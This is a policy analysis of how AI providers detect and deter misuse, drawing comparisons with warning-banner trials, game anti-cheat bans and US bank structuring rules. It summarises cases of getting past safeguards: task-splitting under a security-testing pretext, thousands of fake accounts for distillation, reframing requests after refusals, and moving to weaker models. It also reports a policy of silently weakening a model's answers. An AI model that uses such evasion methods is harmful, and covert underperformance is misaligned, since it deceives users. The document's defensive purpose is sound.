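| Same, with a warning that makes 30% of attackers give up | 52% | 6.5 |
| Useless answer that the attacker mistakes for a real one | 0.1% | 2.9 |
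| Normal answer and a silent flag | 5.5% | 4.9 |

Open refusals work better than silent flags if the attacker learns nothing from them, but learning even a little can reverse this. If the first refusal teaches the attacker enough to lower the monitor's flag rate from 50% to 40%, the attacker finishes 5.8% of the time, slightly more often than with silent flags.

Silent flags are much less effective if a banned attacker loses only an account, because they can return and keep the answers to flagged requests. Silent flags also always let the first answer through, which is a strong reason to refuse instead if one answer could help someone build a biological weapon.

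The useless answer gives the best result in the table only because the attacker never notices that it is useless. An attacker who runs the code or compares the answer with another model's may soon realise that something is wrong, and the answer then works much like a refusal.

### Warning banners for intruders

The assumption that a warning makes 30% of attackers give up is a guess, since nobody has published a trial of such warnings on AI misusers. The nearest experiments in computer security use decoy computers built for hackers to attack. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) describes two experiments in which some decoys showed a warning banner after a break-in and others showed nothing. The first recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second 3,768 on 502.

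The banner made intrusions shorter, but it didn't make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders limit what they do to reduce their risk without giving up. In repeated intrusions, the banner's effect on duration was weaker on computers with more bandwidth, which are probably more useful to a hacker.

Later trials examined what intruders did once inside a system. In *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) found that a message about surveillance made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first intrusions. *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* (2017) discusses another trial, by Testa, Maimon and colleagues. The banner in that trial made intruders with ordinary access less likely to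 enter commands, but had no such effect on those with full administrative control.

If AI misusers react similarly, a warning might reduce the number of requests they send without ending most campaigns. That would limit the help they get but also leave the provider with less evidence.

### Warnings to people seeking illegal images

Warnings have a larger effect on people who are about to do something on impulse. Australian researchers advertised a bodybuilding website to young men and placed fake pornography advertisements on it. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) covers 419 people who tried to reach a site that claimed to show "barely legal" pornography, a legal stand-in for child abuse material. According to CrimeSolutions, 73% of the 100 people who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 48% of the 99 who were warned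 that viewing the material might lead to arrest.

A second trial, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised free pornography for men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. It randomly assigned 528 men to no warning, a text warning, or the same text with an animation of a man being arrested. Of the men shown no warning, 60% tried to enter, compared with 43% of those shown the text alone and 38% of those shown the text with the animation.

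Neither trial shows whether the men who turned back looked for similar material elsewhere. Many had also come across the advertisement by chance, so they had put almost no effort into reaching the site, unlike someone halfway through a long misuse campaign.

The measured effect on a real search engine was smaller. In February 2025, Google changed the warning it shows to people who search for child abuse material. The old warning focused on reporting such material, and the new one emphasises the consequences of seeking it and offers confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared 696,653 search sessions from countries that got the new warning to 371,673 from countries that never had one. The new warning reduced the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points. That reduction is relative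 to the old warning, so the total effect of having a warning could be larger.

Warnings may deter fewer people on services where users are anonymous. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, studied Ahmia, a search engine for the Tor network. Over 140 days, 3.1 million searches triggered a warning. Halfway through, Ahmia replaced its warning with a redesigned page that showed one of nine messages.

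The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% to 15.67%, partly because the new page was easier to use. But the share of searches that triggered a warning didn't detectably change, and messages about arrest reduced it no more than a neutral message did. Ahmia doesn't track individual users, so some people may have stopped making these searches while others started.

A threat of arrest is not very believable on a network designed to hide its users. Someone using an AI service through a disposable account may feel similarly safe. The rise in clicks suggests that a warning can also direct people to a better option. For example, a provider could tell a blocked security researcher how to apply for vetted access.

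### Delayed bans in online games

If a game company bans players as soon as it detects a cheating program, the program's developer can keep changing it until a test account avoids a ban. Many companies therefore record detections silently and later ban many accounts at once, which makes it harder for the developer to work out what triggered the detections.

In February 2023, Valve banned more than 40,000 accounts from its game Dota 2 after recording their cheating for several weeks. An update had added a hidden section of data that the cheating program read but the game never did in normal play. Any account that read it was almost certainly cheating, so Valve could wait and then ban those accounts with little risk of banning innocent players.

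AI providers rarely have evidence this clear, and delay does more harm in their case. A cheater who plays for three more weeks spoils some matches, while an attacker could use that time to collect everything needed for a serious attack. Delayed bans therefore seem better suited to spam or small-scale fraud, where each extra answer does limited harm, than to biological weapons.

### Weaker answers without notice

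Since 2025, AI providers have increasingly used responses between a full answer and a flat refusal. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can, such as a general explanation without detailed instructions. If the user is told what was left out, this is like an open refusal of part of the request.

A switch to another model can be less obvious to users than a refusal or warning. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. The aim was to help people in distress rather than catch attackers. The Decoder reported that users could learn of a switch only by asking. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that some subscribers complained of "silent overrides".

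OpenAI also reroutes suspicious hacking requests in Codex, its programming tool. In February 2026, a user of the forum Hacker News posted a technical log in the thread *Ask HN* of requests for GPT-5.3-Codex that the older GPT-5.2 had answered. The user noticed the switch quickly because the answers were different. By late April, users saw a notice when this happened, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). These reports are informal, but they suggest that a technically skilled attacker could also spot a silent switch.

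The biggest dispute concerned Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Its biology and cybersecurity safeguards openly switched users to another model. But Anthropic had also decided to weaken Fable's answers to requests about developing leading AI models, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original safety document, which listed changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal processing as possible methods. Anthropic expected the weakening to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

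Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the answers they received. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the measure "secret sabotage" (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argued that it plausibly broke a commitment in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The commitment is that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short.

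Anthropic apologised and abandoned the policy within two days. It explained that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust and take longer to build. It said invisible safeguards can target requests more narrowly and produce fewer false positives (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). After the change, Anthropic warned that more innocent users might be blocked while it improved the classifiers.

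A narrow hidden filter has the advantage of affecting fewer innocent people than a broad visible one, but those it does affect may waste days on bad code or draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment. The criticism of Anthropic's silent restrictions on AI research is weaker evidence of how people would react to silent measures against weapons, because many critics also objected to Anthropic restricting the research at all.

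Anthropic now switches flagged requests for AI development to another Claude model and notifies the user. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Letting users see that a request was flagged is fairer to innocent users, but it also means an attacker finds out immediately.

### The duty to give reasons

People can't correct a mistake they don't know about, and a vague warning may not help them much. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained about a warning that didn't identify the prompt that triggered it or the rule involved. The developer said they were building ordinary business software and didn't know what to avoid.

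Telling users exactly what triggered a flag would also help attackers. A provider can compromise by naming the general category of violation and offering an appeal. When OpenAI restricts API access over suspected hacking, for example, the customer gets an error code identifying the cybersecurity policy and can appeal.

In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information at their users' request. If a hosting service restricts a user because their content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the user specific reasons. Restrictions include hiding content, suspending all or part of the service and closing an account.

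The service must state the facts behind its decision, the rule it applied, any use of automated tools and how to challenge the outcome. If it has the user's contact details, it must send this information by the time the restriction starts. Secret restrictions can break this rule. In 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled against the social network X for limiting the visibility of a user's account without properly explaining why.

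Article 17 applies less clearly to AI services. A chatbot stores conversations and uploaded files, but its main purpose is to generate new text, so lawyers disagree about whether it is a hosting service. If it is, the duty would most clearly apply when the provider suspends or bans someone for prompts that break its terms. A single refusal probably wouldn't trigger it, because the user can keep using the service. Rerouting is harder to classify, since losing access to the best model might count as a partial suspension.

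A silent flag doesn't restrict anything by itself, so the provider wouldn't have to disclose the flag until it acted on it. The provider could still delay a ban, as game companies do, but would have to explain the ban when it took effect. That explanation would be most useful to an attacker who could open another account and try again.

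## Lessons from bank rules on split cash deposits

Banks dealt with split activity long before AI providers did. Drug dealers and other criminals who earn cash often want to deposit it in a bank, and splitting it into several small deposits may avoid the attention that a large one attracts. US law therefore requires banks to report large cash transactions and makes it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. All the reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

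### Cash reports and suspicious activity reports

A bank must file a currency transaction report, or cash report, when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, even if it suspects nothing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* rule requires a bank to combine transactions at all its US branches if it knows they are by or for the same person. Two deposits of $6,000 at different branches on a Tuesday therefore require a report. If the customer makes the second deposit on Wednesday or at another bank, no cash report is due.

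A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgement. Under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with four other regulators, a bank must file one if split deposits add up to at least $5,000 and it has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to avoid a cash report. The bank generally has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect at first. The report goes to the government, and the bank may not tell the customer about it.

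Splitting cash to avoid cash reports takes more deposits, and their pattern can lead to a suspicious activity report. Someone depositing $1 million in amounts of up to $9,000 would need 112 deposits. If each carried an independent 1% risk of starting an investigation, they would have a 32% chance of avoiding one. With a reporting threshold of $30,000, they could make 35 deposits of up to $29,000, and their chance of avoiding an investigation would be 70% if the larger deposits were no more suspicious.

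A threshold can therefore be useful even when criminals know it, because it makes their campaign longer. An AI classifier that lets through only small pieces of a harmful task has a similar effect if the company can connect the pieces.

### The gambler with a limousine

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a blackjack debt of $160,000 at a casino in Reno, Nevada. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. After learning that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought several cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank.

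Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf with structuring, which is splitting cash transactions to stay below the amount at which a bank must report them. They didn't claim that the cash came from crime. Ratzlaf admitted that he had wanted to avoid the reports but argued that he hadn't known structuring was illegal. A court convicted him and sentenced him to prison, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. The law punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the majority held that this required proof that he knew structuring was unlawful.

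Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A shop owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and other people might fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The opinion also cites a two-cent tax from 1862 on checks of $20 or more, which someone who owed $20 could lawfully avoid by writing two $10 checks.

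The U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, a guide for prosecutors, reports that prosecutors had to drop many pending cases after the ruling because investigators had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew the law. People already convicted went back to court. In September 1994, eight months after the ruling, Congress removed the word "willfully" for this offence. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the person meant to avoid the report, so Ginsburg's shop owner would be committing a crime even though she earned her money legally.

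Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison for structuring transactions to evade reporting requirements. The maximum rises to ten years if the person is also breaking another US law, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

Congress also made Ratzlaf's method harder to use anonymously. About three weeks after he visited the banks, it passed a law requiring banks to identify anyone who buys a cashier's check with $3,000 or more in cash. The bank records the buyer's identity and gives the record to the Treasury on request. An AI provider could similarly keep a record of moderately suspicious requests and review it only if stronger evidence appears.

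### When splitting is evidence

The timing of Ratzlaf's actions helped show his purpose. He arrived with $100,000, learned about the reporting threshold and immediately switched to smaller amounts. An AI user who asks for a complete hacking tool, is refused and then asks for its components leaves similar evidence. If an attacker asks only for components from the start, the provider has no earlier request for the whole tool to compare them with.

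Even in banking, the amounts alone are weak evidence of evasion. According to the October 2025 guidance, a bank doesn't have to file a suspicious activity report on deposits near $10,000 unless it has some reason to suspect evasion. A restaurant, for example, may take in about $9,000 in cash each day.

An innocent explanation is even more likely for split AI requests than for split cash deposits. Programmers routinely divide a project into small parts, and AI agents do this automatically. Section 5324 covers only financial transactions, so it doesn't make task splitting a crime. A provider can still forbid splitting requests to evade its safeguards, but it would have to infer that purpose from what users write.

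### What the reports achieve

About 335,000 banks, casinos and other businesses file reports with FinCEN. The table combines figures from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), which covers criminal investigations by the US tax authority.

| | Cash reports | Suspicious activity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Filed in fiscal year 2022 | 20.6 million | 4.3 million |
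| Filed in fiscal year 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |
| IRS investigations whose main suspect had at least one | 66.8% | 79.7% |
| IRS investigations that began with one | about 1% | about 10% |

Investigators mostly use the reports to learn more about people they already suspect. The FBI arrested 5,957 people linked to reports in fiscal year 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many of them it would have missed without the reports. With more than 26 million new reports a year, many suspects will be linked to one by coincidence, especially if they handle a lot of cash.

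Law enforcement agencies don't look at most cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, found that agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also use their own systems, but even with those included, agencies accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports during 2023. Preparing reports that go unread takes work, though that work isn't necessarily wasted, since nobody knows in advance which reports an investigator will need.

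In June 2026, members of Congress estimated that compliance costs the financial sector $59 billion a year, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). That is more than $2,000 per cash or suspicious activity report, although the money also pays for other work, such as identity checks. IRS cases linked to reports led to an average of $454 million in forfeited assets and $498 million in restitution over fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Other agencies also recover money, and these figures don't measure the crimes that the rules deter.

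The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011) that authorities worldwide seize less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. The estimate is old, and it is rough because nobody can count undetected money. It still suggests that an AI provider shouldn't judge its monitoring by the number of flags it produces.

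### Defensive reports and closed accounts

A bank that misses a suspicious customer can face a huge fine, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time, so banks have a strong reason to report when in doubt. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in just three cases. The lawmakers complained in their letter that enforcement pushes banks towards "liability mitigation" instead of finding real risks.

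Many US states allow cannabis businesses, but federal law has treated their sales as illegal, so banks file suspicious activity reports on them even when nothing else is wrong. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), roughly 80% of these reports note only that a customer is in the cannabis business. Another 13% or so record that the bank has dropped the customer. Some of those customers may have done something suspicious, but a bank can also decide that an unusual customer isn't worth the trouble.

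AI companies could develop the same habits if they faced large penalties for missed attackers and none for wrongful bans. A virologist or security researcher would then be in much the same position as a cannabis shop seeking a bank account. Closing the customer's account would do the company little harm, but it might deprive the customer of an important tool.

### Should the threshold change?

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and that an adjusted threshold would have reduced cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Because the threshold stayed fixed, banks have gradually had to report more ordinary transactions.

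A House bill, U.S. Congress' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and then adjust it for inflation every five years, according to a January 2026 text from the House Financial Services Committee (2026). The committee has since sent the bill to the full House. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government might raise reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

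Based on the IRS figures, a higher threshold would probably cause investigators to miss some cases. Among investigations with a cash report on the main suspect, 89.1% had at least one report that combined several transactions from the same day. Of the investigations based solely on a cash report, roughly 70% involved combined reports for less than $20,000. But very few investigations begin with a cash report, so a higher threshold might remove millions of reports while losing a small number of cases. Investigators would also lose background information on other suspects.

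FinCEN has tried much lower thresholds near the Mexican border. In March 2025, it ordered some businesses that cash cheques or transfer money to report cash transactions above $200, and that September it raised the threshold to $1,000, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025). A $200 threshold can apply to someone cashing a week's wages.

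FinCEN's *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) applied the $1,000 threshold to parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas from March 2026. According to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026), the current order covers parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico and runs until 1 March 2027. Just before FinCEN announced the current order, The Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court had left in place a block on a cash reporting order.

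Other recent changes mostly reduce the burden on banks. The October 2025 guidance confirmed that they don't have to recheck a customer after every suspicious activity report or document each decision not to file one. In November 2026, regulators dropped a plan to lower the threshold for recording some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, as EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reported.

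### Joining the pieces

Split activity becomes visible only when someone combines the records. FinCEN gives the example of a customer who takes cash to two agents of one money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knows about the other's transaction, but the company knows about both.

FinCEN can connect activity across companies, but only from the reports it receives. Suppose someone deposits $9,000 in cash at each of five banks on the same day. None of the banks has to file a cash report. If each bank independently has a 20% chance of filing a suspicious activity report, there is a 26% chance that FinCEN receives at least two reports to connect. At 40% per bank, this rises to 66%.

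The police can also search by name. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, they can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, to look for accounts and transactions of people reasonably suspected of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal year 2025, requests about 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 matches, or about nine per subject. Most of the banks probably did not know that the others had dealt with the same person.

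Section 314(b) lets banks share information directly with one another and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. More than 7,200 institutions have registered, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing in fiscal year 2025. Some banks may share without mentioning it, but the figure suggests that legal permission alone doesn't make companies share much.

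A government can also start using a sharing system for new purposes. In June 2026, the Treasury let banks share customer information more quickly as part of the government's campaign against illegal immigration, according to The US News' *US widens bank reporting rules tied to immigration efforts*. People who accept a shared database of suspected bioterrorists might object if the government later used it to find immigrants or political opponents.

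### How AI misuse differs

US banks must verify their customers' identities, so a bank can usually connect deposits that the same person makes on different days, and the police know whom to look for. AI providers verify the identities of only some users. Criminals can still use false documents or recruit other people to make deposits, but this is harder than opening another chatbot account with a new phone number.

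Deposits are also easier to add up than an AI system's answers. Anyone who adds $6,000 and $5,000 gets $11,000, but deciding whether two answers about chemistry bring someone closer to a weapon takes expert judgement. Isak and Dressman try to solve this problem by tallying attack components, but their tally covers only attacks that experts have described in advance.

Banks send their reports to one agency, which gave 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies direct access to its search tool in fiscal year 2025. AI companies have no comparable central database of suspicious requests. GAO's findings suggest that such a database would need clear rules for combining records. Some police agencies told GAO that large reports combining unrelated people's cash were useless to them. The same problem could arise when thousands of people use an app through one AI account.

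Timing matters more for AI providers than for banks. People usually launder money after committing a crime, so a report filed 30 days later can still help the police. An attacker who uses AI to plan a crime may have carried it out by then. Authorities can also recover some stolen money, but nobody can take back an answer that an attacker has already read. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses to FinCEN's programme for online fraud, and the programme's partners froze half of this and returned $95.5 million.

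Criminals can avoid banks. FinCEN's warnings in 2025 covered bulk cash smuggling and cryptocurrency kiosks, which work like cash machines for digital money. People who misuse AI can turn to open-weight models, which is probably easier than smuggling cash across a border.

### Sharing between AI companies

An attacker who uses several AI services can stay below the number of flags that triggers an investigation at each company. Suppose five companies each investigate a user after three flags. If an attacker's ten flags are spread evenly, each company records only two and none investigates. If the companies could combine their records, they would reach the limit on the third flag.

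The main channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced AI models. The agreement can help one company block a jailbreak that another has discovered, but it is less useful for linking accounts unless the companies also exchange information about the people behind them.

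Online platforms already share signals linked to child sexual exploitation, such as email addresses and usernames, through Lantern, a program that the industry group Tech Coalition launched in 2023. Each platform then reviews its own accounts. AI companies could use a similar system for suspected weapons development, perhaps exchanging coded payment or identity details to find matches without sending each other readable customer lists.

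AI companies that share evidence about users would have weaker legal protection than banks do. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services may disclose the contents of users' messages, and how it applies to chatbots is unsettled. In the EU, companies need a legal basis to share personal data. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customers could also face antitrust claims, although they would reduce that risk if they shared evidence but each decided separately whom to refuse.

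The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave US companies some protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share signs of hacking, provided they first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. Congress let the law lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before extending it, so companies can't count on such protection lasting. The law was also written for cybersecurity, so it wouldn't clearly cover sharing a series of suspicious biology questions.

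Sharing bans between companies would make mistakes more harmful to innocent users. Suppose each of five companies independently bans 0.1% of innocent users by mistake, and everyone uses all five. If the companies copied one another's bans, about 0.5% of innocent users would lose access to every service. Sharing the evidence and letting each company decide would be safer, but a small company without expert reviewers might simply copy the ban.

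## What providers' enforcement reports show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The latest figures in the table come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earlier ones come from its January 2026 and August 2025 editions and its predecessor, *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
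|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. It may have had more users, attracted more fake accounts or enforced its rules more strictly. Appeals also succeeded about three times as often as before, which could mean the extra bans wrongly affected more people.

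Users appealed only about 3.5% of the bans, so the number of wrongful bans is uncertain. It is probably at least 42,000, the number overturned. If users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, it would be about 1.2 million. But innocent users have more reason to appeal, so the real number is probably well below that.

Anthropic's total number of bans is a poor guide to dangerous misuse. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page lists policy violations, sign-ups from unsupported locations and breaches of the terms of service as grounds for a ban, but the company doesn't publish how many bans fall under each. According to AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026), Anthropic studied 832 malicious hackers' accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It may have banned more hackers than it studied, but 832 is tiny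 compared with the 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 alone. Most bans probably concern spam, fraud, fake accounts and users in blocked countries.

OpenAI publishes no worldwide total of banned accounts, though its *Trust & transparency* page gives other figures for the first half of 2026, such as 126,597 reports about child safety. OpenAI must also publish data on its EU enforcement, broken down by type of violation, method of detection and restriction imposed. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, however, these data count warnings as suspensions and can count several actions over one piece of content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai. Google's threat reports describe individual cases but give no total for Gemini.

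### A spying campaign at machine speed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

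Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but doesn't identify the signal or say whether a monitor had linked several sessions. The hackers' software combined results from many sessions, so investigators had many related sessions to connect. They spent ten days determining the extent of the operation. During that time, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

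Outsiders still don't know how long the campaign had been running, how many accounts it used or how many requests Claude had refused. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. At two requests per second, even a 0.01% risk of detection per request would give the attackers a 49% chance of going undetected for an hour and almost no chance of going undetected for a day. This assumes the risks are independent, but if the story about security testing got one request past a monitor, it might have got every request past it.

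Speed also helps attackers who are eventually detected. One database theft took Claude between two and six hours, so an account that Anthropic found only on the tenth day would have had time for many more thefts.

### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, for a total of over 16 million through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

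None of the three accused labs had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic competes with these labs and hasn't released the underlying records, so its account deserves some caution. The account has some outside support. Anthropic says that industry partners saw the same actors in some cases, and Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions.

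Many of the prompts would have looked harmless on their own. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic linked accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. In Moonshot's case, data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff.

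Bans did not end the copying, because resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a far larger campaign by Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

These cases give a rough upper limit on d, the chance of detection per attempt. If the provider can ban each account only once, bans can't outnumber accounts, so the average number of bans per exchange is at most the number of accounts divided by the number of exchanges.

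| Campaign | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account | Highest possible bans per 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 690 | 1.5 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 | 18 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 270 | 4 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 2,800 | 0.4 |

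The real rates could be much lower, because Anthropic may have banned many of the accounts only after they had done most of their work. The figures also leave out any exchanges that Anthropic failed to connect with a campaign. They cover only copying, and a provider would probably act faster on requests about weapons.

Losing accounts is a small expense for an AI company. The average US price of a fake phone verification is 26 cents, so verifying 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200, plus whatever the company spent on payment cards and hiding its location.

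Another case in the September report comes closest to a real test of persistence. A company that Anthropic doesn't name sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the failures evidently had little lasting effect on the company, which then used the techniques that worked in a larger copying campaign. If each request had carried even a 0.1% risk of being detected and stopped, the company would have had about a 0.0006% chance of sending them all.

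### Biology requests that led to an investigation

In the first of Anthropic's five biology cases, a blocked request involving a grant application about the chikungunya virus led the company to a platform that gave life scientists hidden access to Claude. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to shut down the networks that hid its users' locations, and informed governments and other AI companies.

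Anthropic detected the campaign, alerted others and banned every account it could find, but the main effect was a short interruption. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, while the scientists continued to reach Claude through business partners with zero data retention. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

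In a second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with planning and data analysis. The safeguards reduced what the researcher gained in the weeks before the ban.

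A third account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. Its operator logged in through the same intermediary servers as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Before the investigation, one customer had used Claude to write a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was about orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. The classifiers did not block it because the proposed research focused on weakening a virus.

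The last two cases involved toxins. Anthropic banned both users for accessing Claude from an unsupported region, so a count of bans by reason might not include them under biology.

### Users who gave themselves away

According to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, which is about two a month. In several cases, the users supplied much of the evidence themselves.

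OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media posts criticising American data centres and tariffs. Work reports that one group uploaded to ChatGPT explained its goals and how it planned to avoid detection on social networks. OpenAI banned both groups and found that their posts had attracted little attention. The report does not give the number of ChatGPT accounts or how long they had been active.

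A user tied to Chinese law enforcement repeatedly asked ChatGPT to edit reports about a campaign against government critics. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the campaign involved hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a phishing case in which someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

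Google's *AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025 describes similar mistakes. An Iranian hacking group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server. This disclosure helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. In another case, Gemini refused to help a China-linked user find weaknesses in a computer system. The user then claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest, got useful answers and later used the same excuse again. A monitor with access to the first refusal could have treated the new excuse as evidence of misuse, but Google doesn't say whether it found the user this way.

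### After the ban

Several groups are known to have returned. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report has a chapter on renewed activity by an influence operation called STORM-2035. That October, OpenAI reported that another operation, probably Russian, had returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. It banned the accounts and said it expected the people behind the operation to try again.

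Other users move to a different model. Anthropic saw employees of the Chinese company Zhipu give up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, which had stronger safeguards. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought these had weaker protection. This is good evidence that safeguards can discourage an attacker from using a particular model, but the attacker could still use other models.

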